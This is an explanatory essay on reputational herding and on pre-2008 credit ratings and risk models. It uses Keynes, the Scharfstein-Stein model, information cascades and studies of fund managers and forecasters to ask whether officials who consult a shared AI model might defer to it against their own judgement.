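# Reputational herding, credit ratings and risk models before 2008 as precedents for deference to AI

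## What is being compared, and what does a reader need to know first?

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was describing a long-term investor who manages other people's money and answers for it to a committee, a board or a bank. Because this investor buys what most people would not, his employers think he is rash. Success only makes them surer of this, and if he does badly at first, which Keynes thought very likely, they show him little mercy.

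Economists use the term "reputational herding" for doing what others do, against one's own information, to protect one's reputation for ability. If the decision turns out badly, the follower shares the blame instead of bearing all of it. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein turned this idea into a formal model in 1990.

Keynes had said much the same of bankers five years before. *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931), written during a banking crisis, defines a "sound" banker as one who fails in the orthodox way, together with his fellows, "so that no one can really blame him". The essay criticizes bankers, but it also gives a reason to be lenient with them. Keynes thought the banks failed because of a fall in prices that very few people foresaw and no individual banker caused. When everybody fails at once, a common misfortune is often a more likely explanation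 than one person's incompetence, so an employer who forgives people for failing together is not necessarily foolish.

Keynes gave no data for either remark. In the 1936 chapter, criticism from committees comes last in his list of what discourages independent investors, after the difficulty of the work, the risk of bad mistakes, the wish for quick results and the need to avoid borrowing. He also described a reason to follow the crowd that has nothing to do with reputation, which is to avoid losing money. An investor who believes a share is worth 30 would be unwise to pay 25 for it if he expects the market to value it at 20 in three months.

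The question is whether Keynes's remark also fits officials who consult the same AI. Suppose that planning officers or tax inspectors across a country put their hard cases to one AI model, or to several that make similar mistakes. An officer who doubts a recommendation can override it, but if she turns out to be wrong, she is wrong alone, whereas if she follows a mistaken recommendation, she shares the error with everyone else who followed it. If that difference were enough to make officials adopt advice they privately think is mistaken, the model would have become a consensus source, meaning a source whose answer many decision-makers adopt and the people who judge them accept as a reasonable basis for a decision. Before 2008, banks, investors and regulators had sources of roughly this kind in credit ratings and in a family of risk models called Value-at-Risk.

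### Who decides, who judges, and what each can see

A head teacher has to choose a reading scheme. Every neighbouring school uses scheme A, but she has tried scheme B with one class and believes it works better. She is the decision-maker, and what she saw in that class is her private signal, meaning information about the right choice that others cannot see. The school's governors, who never saw the trial class, are the evaluator and will judge her by next year's results. In other settings the evaluator may be an employer, a market, a legislature or the voters. If scheme A disappoints, it will have disappointed at the neighbouring schools too, so the governors will probably blame the scheme, whereas they will blame her if scheme B disappoints.

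She might also choose scheme A for the better reason that the other heads may know something she does not. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) shows how such copying can lead a group to a bad decision even when nobody cares about reputation. Of 100 investors considering an emerging market, 20 think it is a good investment and 80 do not. If they pooled their views, they would stay out. But they decide one after another, each seeing only what the earlier ones did, and the first few happen to be optimists. Some of the pessimists take those purchases as a sign of good information and buy as well. Their purchases look like further evidence to the next investors, and most of the 100 may end up investing. In this process, called an informational cascade, people copy because they sincerely believe that the others know more.

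When interest rates rise, many investors sell shares on the same day without copying one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this spurious herding and regard it as efficient, since people with similar problems and similar information ought to reach similar decisions. They count behavior as true herding only when knowing what others did reverses a person's choice, and they warn that telling the two apart in real data may be impossible. The same warning applies to AI. A hundred officials who put the same question to the same model may all do the same thing without any of them having suppressed a doubt. But their agreement is not necessarily efficient, because they are responding to a recommendation that may be wrong rather than to a fact such as a rise in interest rates.

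### Ratings, tranches, capital and Value-at-Risk

A credit rating is an agency's published grade of how likely a debtor is to repay. The scale usually runs from AAA down to D, for default, and on many scales a debt graded BBB-minus or higher counts as "investment grade". A rating covers only the risk that the debt won't be repaid. It does not show whether an investment is worth its price, just as a restaurant's hygiene score does not show whether the meal is worth its price. *The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), makes the same point about ratings and adds that a rating is not a guarantee and should not replace the investor's own analysis. It also notes that the largest agencies charge the organisations whose debts they grade, and that there is no agreed method for measuring how accurate ratings are.

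Many of the ratings that failed in 2007 and 2008 belonged to mortgage-backed securities. Lenders pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. Duca (2013), in *Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, explains that some of these claims looked safe, even though the borrowers were risky, because other claims on the same pool would absorb losses first. Each class of claims is called a tranche. Suppose borrowers owe a pool $100 million, and the bottom tranche bears the first $5 million of losses, the middle tranche the next $15 million, and the top tranche the rest. If $10 million goes unpaid, the bottom tranche loses all of its value, the middle tranche loses a third, and the top tranche loses nothing. The top tranche loses money only if losses exceed $20 million.

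Banks then repeated the process with collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a security backed by a pool of debts, often the riskier tranches of many mortgage-backed securities. Banks cut this second pool into tranches too, with a new AAA tranche at the top, as shown in a diagram by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the US panel that reported on the crisis in 2011.

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so nobody can demand it back. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) stress in *Bank capital and liquidity* that it is not a reserve of money in a vault, though people speak of it that way. A bank with capital is in a similar position to someone who buys a house for £200,000 with £20,000 of her own money and borrows the rest. If the house falls in value to £185,000, she bears the loss, and a sale would still repay the lender. If it falls to £170,000,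 her own money is gone and the lender is £10,000 short. A capital requirement obliges a bank to fund at least a certain share of an asset with its own money, with a larger share for riskier assets, as the Bank of England's *What is capital?* also explains.

Before 2008, bank capital rules often relied on rating agencies to judge how risky each asset was. Mayer (2010), in *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs*, notes that the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries set common standards, approved procedures that let banks hold less capital if they bought highly rated securities. Writing an outside judgement into a rule like this is called hard-wiring.

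Value-at-Risk, or VaR, was the other common yardstick. It is the loss that a bank estimates its portfolio will exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A one-day VaR of $10 million at 99 per cent means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. It does not indicate whether the loss on such a day will be slightly more than $10 million or many times more. In *The Turner Review* (2009), Britain's Financial Services Authority put part of its explanation of the crisis under the heading "Misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths".

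### The crisis of 2007–2009

Average American house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, according to *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath* (Weinberg, 2013), while lenders extended "subprime" mortgages to people with weak credit records or small deposits. As long as prices rose, a borrower in difficulty could sell at a gain or borrow more. Once they stopped rising, losses mounted. New Century, a leading subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, and the rating agencies soon downgraded large numbers of mortgage securities. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas announced that it could find no market for assets in three of its funds. The Council on Foreign Relations, in its timeline, treats this as the point when the crisis became global. The United States entered a recession in December. In the spring of 2008 JPMorgan Chase took over the investment bank Bear Stearns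 with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and late that summer the government seized Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought and insured mortgages. In September another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, filed for bankruptcy, and a day later the Federal Reserve aided the insurer AIG. Credit markets seized up. By the time the recession ended in June 2009, US output had fallen 4.3 per cent from its peak. Unemployment, which was below 5 per cent before the recession, later reached 10 per cent.

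Sources disagree about how much the ratings contributed to the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that it could not have happened without the rating agencies. US Senate investigators went further, according to Banker & Tradesman, and thought the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 were perhaps the immediate trigger. Standard & Poor's, one of the three big agencies, replied in a statement printed by HousingWire that its downgrades had reflected the collapse in credit quality and had not caused it. The Commission also blamed heavy borrowing, funding that banks had to renew every night, and supervisors who did not use their powers. It expressly denied that "computer models gone haywire" had produced the crisis. Ratings and risk models did their damage in a system with very little capital to absorb mistakes, so even if AI advice closely resembles those tools, that alone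 would not be reason to expect a disaster of the same size.

### Four reasons to rely on someone else's judgement

One reason to defer to an outside judgement is that it is better than one's own. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns, recalled that nobody at the firm was equipped to tell whether one bank's AA security was better than another's (quoted in Mayer). If so, relying on the rating was sensible, at least until someone had grounds to distrust the agencies.

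Or someone may rely on an outside judgement because it takes less time than forming their own. Going through thousands of loan files takes weeks, while looking up a rating takes seconds. The Commission found that some institutions had bought mortgage securities they never examined or did not care to examine. Such a buyer has no private signal to suppress because it never acquired one. It is deferring, which means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without making its own assessment.

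In other cases the rules require it. Mayer writes that US state insurance commissioners eventually barred insurers from buying bonds rated below BBB and made them sell any bond that fell below that rating. Insurers had to comply even if their own analysts disagreed with the rating.

Finally, reliance may protect against blame. A fund manager whose AAA security collapsed could point to the rating, and to all the other managers who had bought because of it. This motive, which Keynes described, is the hardest to document, because few people will admit to it and the purchase looks the same whatever the reason for it. Cayne's remark, for example, can be read as a confession of ignorance, an account of how to save effort, or an excuse.

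People with different motives for deferring to a source respond differently when circumstances change. Someone who relies on a source for its quality will drop it if she learns it is poor. Someone who defers because checking is too much work will respond to an easier way of checking, and someone who defers because a rule requires it will respond to the rule's repeal. Someone who defers to avoid blame will keep following a source she has good reason to doubt. She becomes more independent when nobody can trace the decision to her, or when the evaluator can see the information she acted on. Neither better models nor looser rules would change her motive.

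### Three conditions for the precedent to apply to AI

The first condition is that many officials use sources that make similar errors, even if the sources are different products. Investors before 2008 could choose among three large rating agencies, but by Mayer's account the three had almost identical records on mortgage securities. The relevant measure is error correlation, the degree to which two sources are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when error correlation is high across many decision-makers. In that case, an official who compares two models' answers gets a less independent second opinion than she thinks.

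Following the source must also be safer for the official than deciding alone, which may not be true of AI. An investor who relied on an AAA rating was doing what his profession considered prudent, but a voter or a minister may think less of an official who let a machine decide. Following the AI would then damage her reputation even when the advice was good.

The remaining condition is that joint errors do more harm than scattered ones. Suppose 100 officials each face one decision and each have a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. On average five will be wrong, whether or not they share a source. If they err independently, the chance that more than fifteen are wrong is below one in ten thousand. If they all follow one source, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 are wrong and a 95 per cent chance that none is. Whether this difference matters depends on how harm grows with the number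 of mistakes. One bank that has misjudged its mortgages can sell them to other banks, but if all 100 banks have made the same misjudgement, there is nobody to sell to, and the damage is far more than 100 times as great. By contrast, 100 wrongly refused parking permits do about 100 times as much harm as one.

A shared AI model could do serious harm even if only the first and third of these conditions hold, because officials who sincerely trust it will all repeat its mistakes together. But if evaluators punish officials for relying on AI, an official with doubts has good reason to act on them, and the part of the 2008 comparison that Keynes described no longer applies.

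## Why would a manager follow the consensus against their own information?

The employers in Keynes's remark may be reasoning correctly from the evidence rather than being lazy or conventional. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that such an employer may judge managers less harshly when they fail together. A manager who understands this may copy other people's investments even when he has substantial information against them. Copying is rational for him because it protects his reputation in the labour market, but it is inefficient for society.

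### Two managers and an evaluator

Anna and Ben manage other people's money, and each has to decide whether to invest in the same kind of project. Anna decides first. Ben sees her decision, but not the information behind it, before making his own. Later everyone learns whether the project was good or bad. An evaluator compares both decisions with the outcome and revises their opinion of each manager.

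Scharfstein and Stein call each manager either "smart" or "dumb". Before deciding, each manager receives a private signal that the project is good or bad. A smart manager's signal is usually right, while a dumb manager's is noise. Neither Anna nor Ben knows which type they are, so neither can be sure how far to trust their signal. Both care only about the evaluator's opinion of them. Real managers usually care about profits too, but leaving profits out makes it easier to see the effect of caring about reputation.

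Much of the argument depends on a further assumption that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides on the model, *Reputational Herding* (2011), explain that smart managers "observe a piece of the same truth" while dumb ones observe unrelated noise. If a project fails because of something nobody could have foreseen, such as a sudden change in the law, the best-informed people will all have expected it to succeed. Keynes made the same point in defence of the bankers of 1931.

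### A worked example

Suppose the project is as likely to be good as bad, and half of all managers are smart. Smart managers' signals are right 80 per cent of the time and always agree. Dumb managers' signals are coin tosses. A manager's reputation is the probability the evaluator assigns to that manager being smart, so Anna and Ben both start at 0.5.

Since Anna does not know her type, she should expect her signal to be right 65 per cent of the time, halfway between 80 and 50. If the evaluator assumes that she acts on her signal, her reputation will rise to 0.62 when she is right and fall to 0.29 when she is wrong. She therefore has an incentive to act on her signal, which gives her an average reputation of 0.50, compared with 0.40 if she acts against it.

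Ben's position is different because the evaluator can compare him with Anna. Imagine 400 pairs of managers who all face a good project. In 100 pairs both managers are smart, in 100 only Anna is, in 100 only Ben is, and in 100 neither is. Both managers receive the wrong signal in 20 of the pairs where both are smart, in 10 where only Anna is, in 10 where only Ben is, and in 25 where neither is. That makes 65 pairs, and Ben is smart in 30 of them. So if the evaluator assumes that each manager followed their own signal, Ben's reputation after both are wrong is 30/65, or about 0.46.

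Anna is right and Ben is wrong in 75 pairs. None of these pairs has two smart managers, because smart managers always see the same thing. Only Anna is smart in 40 of them, only Ben in 10, and neither in 25, so Ben's reputation after being wrong alone is 10/75, or about 0.13. The same method gives the other two figures.

| Ben's reputation afterwards | Anna was right | Anna was wrong |
|---|---|---|
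| Ben was right | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Ben was wrong | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The evaluator marks Ben down very little for being wrong if Anna was wrong too, which is what sharing the blame means in the model. Less intuitively, Ben also gets less credit for being right alone than for being right with her. Two managers who disagree cannot both be smart, so the evaluator marks Ben down for the disagreement, whoever turns out to be right.

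Suppose Anna has invested and Ben's signal is bad. Their signals are equally reliable, so they cancel out and leave Ben with even odds that the project is good. If he copies Anna, his reputation will end up at either 0.65 or 0.46, an average of about 0.56. If he acts on his own signal, it will end up at either 0.53 or 0.13, an average of 0.33. He therefore does better by investing, despite his bad signal. With a good signal, he would have even less reason to go against Anna's decision.

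### Why honest choice breaks down

These figures apply if the evaluator believes Ben is acting on his own signal. But an evaluator who can do the same arithmetic will see that Ben would copy Anna whatever his signal was. His decision therefore reveals nothing about his signal, and his reputation stays at 0.5 whether the project succeeds or fails. Anna's still moves to 0.62 or 0.29, because her decision reveals something about her signal.

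Ben receives no blame in this equilibrium, so blame isn't being shared. The 0.46 and the 0.13 explain why he can't credibly promise to act on his own signal. If he unexpectedly broke with Anna, and the evaluator concluded that his signal must have contradicted hers, his reputation would average 0.33 instead of staying at 0.5, which is enough to deter him.

Copying Anna does not improve Ben's reputation in the long run. If he always acted on his signal and the evaluator knew it, his reputation would average 0.6 when he agreed with Anna and 0.33 when he did not. They would agree five times out of eight, so his overall average would be 0.5, the same as when he copies her. He is tempted to copy her only after he receives a signal that contradicts her choice.

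Ben's employer may well lose money as a result. Suppose a good project earns $10 million and a bad one loses $15 million. After a good signal, Anna is right to invest, because a 65 per cent chance of success gives an expected profit of $1.25 million. If Ben's signal is bad, the chance of success falls back to 50 per cent and the same investment has an expected loss of $2.5 million, but he invests anyway. A third manager would learn nothing from Ben's investment and would face the same choice as he did. A hundred managers could invest because of Anna's signal alone, and to an outsider it would look as though each had approved the project independently.

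Scharfstein and Stein's mathematics show that Ben's signal goes unused, which is a weaker result than the label "herding" suggests. Moreno de Barreda points out that once Ben's decision carries no information, an arrangement in which he always does the opposite of Anna would be just as stable. Concluding that he copies her requires a further, plausible assumption about how people interpret his choices.

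### Do smart people have to make the same mistakes?

Scharfstein and Stein wrote that their herding result would fail if smart managers' errors were independent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) disagreed in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original article.

When errors are independent, the evaluator judges Ben's ability only by whether he was right, not by whether he agreed with Anna. His reputation will be 0.62 if he is right and 0.29 if he is wrong. When his signal contradicts Anna's decision, either choice is equally likely to be right, so copying her and ignoring her both give him an average reputation of 0.45. He gains nothing by copying, so he may as well follow his own signal. Scharfstein and Stein had this case in mind.

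Ottaviani and Sørensen noticed that the tie depends on the project having even odds at the start. Suppose that 60 per cent of such projects are good. Anna invests after a good signal, and Ben's bad signal cancels hers out, so he again believes the project has a 60 per cent chance of being good. Copying her now gives him an average reputation of 0.48, against 0.42 for acting on his own signal, so he copies her even though smart managers' errors are independent. Scharfstein and Stein had ruled out such cases by assuming that smart and dumb managers receive good signals equally often, which in this example is possible only at even odds. Ottaviani and Sørensen also showed that if a third, neutral signal is possible, Ben may herd even when the odds are even.

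However, Ben now has a different reason for copying Anna. Being right is good for his reputation, and investing is more likely to be right. Being wrong alongside Anna would hurt his reputation as much as being wrong alone. On the last slide, Moreno de Barreda asks whether this is really herding. It is in the sense that Ben's decision no longer reflects his signal. It can still hurt his employer, because the evaluator counts only whether he was right. If a bad project would lose far more than a good one would earn, a 60 per cent chance of success is a poor reason to invest. But Keynes described safety in numbers, and here there is none. Managers who care about their reputations can follow one another without it, so evidence that they move together does not by itself show that they are sharing the blame.

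Scharfstein and Stein (2000) replied to Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*, also under the title *Herd Behavior and Investment*. The comment had concluded that herding does require their mechanism, sharing the blame, when managers know a good deal about their own ability. In the worked example at even odds, a manager will contradict Anna if he puts his own chance of being smart above about 0.55, provided that smart managers' errors are independent. If smart managers always see the same thing, he needs to put it above 0.67. Between those two figures, he follows her only because their errors are correlated.

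### Copying because others may know better

In an informational cascade, people with no concern for reputation copy others who seem to know more. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) works through the simplest version.

The first person to decide whether to adopt something acts on her private signal. The second copies her if his own signal agrees with her action, and tosses a coin if it does not. If both adopt, the third person should adopt even if his own signal is bad. He knows that the first person's signal was good and that the second person's probably was, and together these outweigh his own. The fourth person learns nothing from the third and faces the same problem. He therefore adopts too, as does everyone after him,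 whatever their own signals.

If each signal is right 65 per cent of the time, as Anna's was, there is a 77 per cent chance that herding starts as soon as two people have decided. Under Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, people late in the sequence will be right about 69 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 65 per cent they would manage by ignoring one another. If they could see the earlier signals as well as the earlier actions, they would eventually be almost certain to choose correctly. People can also settle on a wrong answer in Banerjee's version, where they choose from a continuous range of options and only one pays anything.

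A slightly better-informed leader makes the group less accurate. If the first person's signal is right 66 per cent of the time and everyone else's 65 per cent, everyone after her should defer to her. The group is then right 66 per cent of the time instead of 69. Bikhchandani and colleagues find the same effect when the better signal is a public announcement. A published source that is only a little more reliable than its readers can therefore reduce the group's accuracy, even though each reader is sensible to follow it. The source must be considerably better to make up for the private information that people stop using.

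Ottaviani and Sørensen show that models of cascades and reputational herding produce the same behaviour when signals are independent and of this simple kind, and payoffs are suitable. In other cases, one kind of herding occurs without the other. Ben's $15 million gamble is reputational herding without a cascade, because he would have stayed out if he had been investing his own money.

A cascade also ends much more easily than a herd that protects reputations, at least with the numbers used here. People in a cascade know that it rests on very little information, so a single new piece of public information, no better than one person's signal, can make them reconsider. Suppose that in the original example with correlated errors, after Anna invests, a public report that is right 65 per cent of the time agrees with Ben's signal that the project is bad. Ben is now 65 per cent sure that Anna was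 wrong. But if the evaluator takes his decision at face value, copying her still gives him an average reputation of 0.53, against 0.39 for staying out. He would have to be about 88 per cent sure she was wrong before he stayed out, while someone who cared only about making the right choice would do so once he was more than 50 per cent sure.

### Making the decision the market wants to see

A manager may also suppress what she knows when there is no other manager to copy. *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) considers managers who care about their company's current share price and therefore make the decision the market wants to see. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) groups that paper with Scharfstein and Stein's because both study behaviour that comes from wanting to look good to an observer.

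Suppose a company has to launch one of two products, and investors think there is a 70 per cent chance that the first is better. The manager's market research, which is right 80 per cent of the time, favours the second. Together, these give the second product a 63 per cent chance of being better. If she launches it, and investors infer what her research found, they will value the company on that 63 per cent. If she launches the first product instead, they will assume that her research supported it and put the chance that she has chosen well at 90 per cent, so she launches the first.

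Investors will eventually realise that she would launch the first product whatever her research found. They will then stop drawing conclusions from her decision and return to their original estimate of 70 per cent. That is still higher than 63, so she has no reason to change. The company makes the better choice 70 per cent of the time, although using her research could have raised that to 80.

The manager goes against her own information because of what her audience already believes, and this can happen even if no colleague makes the same mistake. Officials might therefore follow an AI model against their own judgement if the public had great faith in it, and reject its good advice if the public distrusted it.

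### Does a high reputation free a manager from the herd?

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, even a manager with an excellent reputation can lose by acting on their own information. If Ben's initial reputation is 0.8 instead of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, acting on a signal that contradicts Anna's decision gives him an average reputation of 0.67, while copying her gives him 0.81. His loss from disagreeing is smaller than it was when his reputation started at 0.5.

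*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (2025) presents a model with the opposite result, in which decision-makers with a high reputation are less likely to herd. This is because a good reputation gives them more confidence in their private signals and protects them from the penalty for a bad outcome.

Such protection could matter if employers do not respond to every small change in a manager's reputation. Suppose that Ben's employer dismisses him if his reputation falls below 0.3 and otherwise does nothing. If he starts at 0.5, being wrong alone lowers his reputation to 0.13 and he loses his job, whereas being wrong with Anna lowers it only to 0.46 and he keeps his job. If he starts at 0.8, being wrong alone lowers it only to 0.38, so he is safe whatever he does and can act on his own signal. Whether reputation makes managers bold may therefore depend on how their employers use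 it. A manager with a strong reputation has some room for mistakes if the main danger is dismissal, but still has something to lose by disagreeing if pay rises and falls with every change of opinion about him.

The same paper finds that herding becomes more likely when experts' information is highly correlated, and uses this to distinguish copying to protect a reputation from copying to learn. When well-informed people all see much the same evidence, disagreeing with them looks worse, so a manager worried about his reputation has more reason to conform. A manager who wants to learn from others has less reason to copy them, because they know little that he does not. The paper tests its model on stock analysts by comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability.

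### Who herds, and who gains by standing apart

In all these models, the people most likely to conform are those who are unsure of their own ability. Ben follows Anna partly because a contrary signal makes him doubt himself as well as her. Their evaluators also believe that competent people see the same thing. Without that belief, being wrong together would no longer protect anyone's reputation, even if everybody went on making the same mistakes. An official who follows an AI model would share the blame in Scharfstein and Stein's sense only if her superiors thought that a capable official would probably have reached the same answer as the model. It would not be enough for them to know that thousands of other officials had followed it.

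Timing matters too, because Ben would be honest if he had to commit himself before learning Anna's decision. Acting on his signal would then give him an average reputation of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for acting against it. When people have to speak in turn, it helps if the most respected go last. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some present-day courts, such as those of the US Navy, use a similar order. However, Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, reports later work by Ottaviani and Sørensen showing that changing the order of speakers can draw out only part of what a committee knows. She also describes a model by Visser and Swank in which members confer before voting. Their concern for reputation leads them to present a united front and may distort the decision.

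A manager who is fairly sure of her own ability can show it by disagreeing, because less able managers are afraid to. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that some managers with no particular reason to trust themselves also contradict their predecessors to look talented. They call this "antiherding" and consider it as inefficient as herding. An employer who rewards independence may therefore get managers who disagree only to look talented, along with those who know something.

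Career stage can affect how strongly managers react to new information. Valsecchi describes a model by Prendergast and Stole in which managers know their own ability and make a series of investments. Early on they overreact to new information, because able managers' decisions vary more and everyone wants to look able. Later they react too little, because a large change of course would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong. In a model by Li, also in Valsecchi's survey, however, changing one's mind can be a sign of ability if able people's information improves faster than other people's.

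People gain most from departing from the consensus when only the most accurate person gets a prize. Suppose that many forecasters predict next year's inflation, the closest one wins, and those who tie split the winnings. A forecaster who stays near the consensus may well be right but would share the prize with many others. Someone who correctly predicts an unusual figure shares it with fewer people, so each forecaster gives her own information more weight than an honest forecast would. Her published figure is therefore further from the consensus than what she really expects, and a reader can estimate her real expectation by moving the figure part of the way back.

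## Do professionals herd to protect their careers?

Trading records and published forecasts show what people did but seldom why. If twenty fund managers buy airline shares in the same month, they may all have read that fuel prices were falling. Or some may have copied colleagues who seemed well informed, while others feared being the only one to miss a rise. Researchers can partly rule out the first explanation by allowing for public news and differences in investment style. Bikhchandani and Sharma think any remaining similarity could come from informational cascades, concern for reputation or the way firms pay their managers. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to know what each manager privately expected, which they rarely do.

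Herding is also hard to measure. Every buyer of a share needs a seller, so a whole market cannot join a buying herd. Researchers have to look for herding in a smaller group of people who do the same job and can see what the others are doing. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that investors learn about one another's holdings of a single share soon enough to copy them, and think investors are more likely to herd into a whole industry or country.

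Most field studies partly avoid the problem by comparing people who have different amounts to lose. A young manager has a short record, so one unusual decision can change an employer's opinion of her more. If younger managers stay closer to the crowd than older ones when both see the same news, fear for their careers may be the reason. But younger managers may also know less, which would give them a good reason to copy others even if their jobs were safe.

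### Fund managers who stand apart

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers who were each running a growth or growth-and-income share fund alone in January 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if he lost the fund and then either disappeared from fund management or moved to a smaller fund. The termination rate was 15.5 per cent a year. They measured how unconventional a manager was by comparing the fund's holdings in each of ten industries with the average for funds of the same type.

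Among managers with similarly poor returns, those who invested more unconventionally were more likely to lose their jobs. The table shows how much higher, in percentage points, the risk of termination was for a manager whose industry mix was one standard deviation more unusual than average.

| Manager's age | Fund trailed the market | Fund beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| 45 | +2.7 | +0.4 |

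Only the figures for funds that trailed the market are statistically significant. They are direct evidence that employers are harder on people who fail alone than on people who fail along with others, as Keynes claimed. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a manager also gets less credit for being right alone than for being right with others. The 2.0 for successful young managers is consistent with this, but it could be due to chance.

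Younger managers behaved as though they knew about the penalty. A manager ten years younger than average held an industry mix about 11 per cent closer to the norm, and the difference was similar on two other measures of boldness. The effect is modest, since age, fund size, fund type and the year together explained a tenth or less of the variation in how unconventional managers were.

Employers may have had other reasons to punish unusual portfolios. A company that markets a growth fund promises its customers a certain style of investment, and they may be upset if the manager departs from it. Chevalier and Ellison give the example of Jeff Vinik, who left Fidelity's Magellan fund after the press criticised him for concentrating on technology shares in 1995 and then moving into cash and bonds. He trailed the market by six percentage points in 1996, but his overall record was outstanding. A manager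 could lose his job for breaking the company's promise even if nobody doubted his ability. This doesn't easily explain why young managers should suffer more, unless companies allow proven managers more freedom, which Chevalier and Ellison think likely.

Young managers also had a reason for caution that did not depend on their colleagues. Their risk of termination fell steeply as their returns rose towards the market's, but hardly changed once they were ahead. A failed gamble could therefore raise that risk far more than a successful one could lower it, so it was safest to hold something close to the whole market. But young managers who beat the market with an unusual industry mix were more likely to be promoted, by 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation. That offsets some of the pressure to conform, although the estimate rests on only 38 promotions.

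Fear of dismissal does not always make people cautious. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk-Taking* confirms that fund managers take less risk relative to their peers when their jobs are less secure, other things being equal. But managers who have fallen far behind tend to take more risk, even though they are more likely to be fired. A manager who expects to be fired anyway may have little reason to stay with the crowd.

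### Copying that keeps a job and loses money

Chevalier and Ellison measured how similar portfolios were, but portfolios can be similar without any copying. Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, came closer to measuring copying by asking whether a fund bought what other institutions had bought in the previous quarter. They studied 2,255 American equity funds between 1990 and 2009. They controlled for company size, share price relative to book value and recent returns, since funds with the same style would tend to choose the same shares anyway.

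The average fund hardly followed the crowd. When institutions' earlier purchases of a share were one standard deviation higher, the fund's purchases were only about 0.02 standard deviations higher. But funds varied widely, and some regularly traded against the crowd. The tenth of funds that followed the crowd most closely earned 2.28 per cent a year less than the tenth that followed it least. The gap persisted for up to two years, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Purchases by the most independent funds also helped predict what other institutions would buy next.

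Jiang and Verardo then looked at funds with a single manager. Among less experienced managers, those who most resisted the crowd had a 7.4 per cent chance of termination in a given quarter, compared with 5.1 per cent for those who followed it most. These figures are adjusted for past performance. Among experienced managers, the chances were 4.4 and 4.0 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Less experienced managers also herded more than experienced ones.

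If these terminations were dismissals, employers were more likely to keep inexperienced managers who copied, even though copying predicted poor returns. That is close to what Keynes described. However, Jiang and Verardo counted a manager as terminated if they left a fund and disappeared from the data, which could include a talented manager who left for a hedge fund. Chevalier and Ellison had the same concern about departures. If many managers were leaving for better jobs, departures should have risen among the best performers, but Chevalier and Ellison found no such rise.

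The gap in returns is also compatible with managers copying others to learn from them. A manager who knows her own research is poor may sensibly rely on other people's, and her fund may do badly because she always trades late. Following the crowd could still be the best way she has to serve her investors, and it would protect her job only as a side effect.

### Analysts and economic forecasters

Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found a similar difference between young and old stock analysts. Younger analysts' forecasts of company earnings were closer to the consensus, and they tended to publish after older analysts had. Unlike Ben in Scharfstein and Stein's model, who has to decide second, these analysts could choose when to publish. Waiting let them stay safely close to the consensus, but it also gave them more information, so the timing fits either a wish to protect their careers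 or a wish to forecast accurately.

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found the same pattern among economists. He used about two decades of year-end forecasts in *Business Week*, in which dozens of economists predicted figures such as the next year's unemployment rate and national output. As forecasters grew older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. Lamont told *The University of Chicago Magazine* that forecasters are paid for their reputation, by which he meant improving their firm's image or bringing in clients.

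Young economists and young fund managers both stayed near the consensus. Among those who left it, independent funds did better than the rest, while radical forecasters did worse. Lamont's established forecasters look more like people exaggerating to attract attention than people who finally feel free to say what they believe. If so, the young forecasters may have been more honest as well as more accurate, and their closeness to the consensus would not show that they were suppressing their own views.

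Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test from an earlier version of Lamont's paper on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. His results contradicted Lamont's, and he traced the conflict to a difference in method between the two surveys. Unlike Lamont's survey, the Philadelphia survey is anonymous, which could matter because a forecaster cannot attract clients with a bold prediction that nobody knows is hers. If anonymity explains the conflict, it would support Lamont's view that reputation was behind the radical forecasts. Otherwise, Stark's results suggest that the link between age and boldness depends on which forecasters are studied.

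### The young or the well regarded?

Age is only a rough guide to what people have to lose. Experienced fund managers used to take more risk than inexperienced ones, but in more recent data they do not. They seem to have lost some job security since the 1990s, as companies have begun to watch their results more closely. The change is easier to explain if people become cautious when their jobs are at risk than if caution comes from youth or ignorance.

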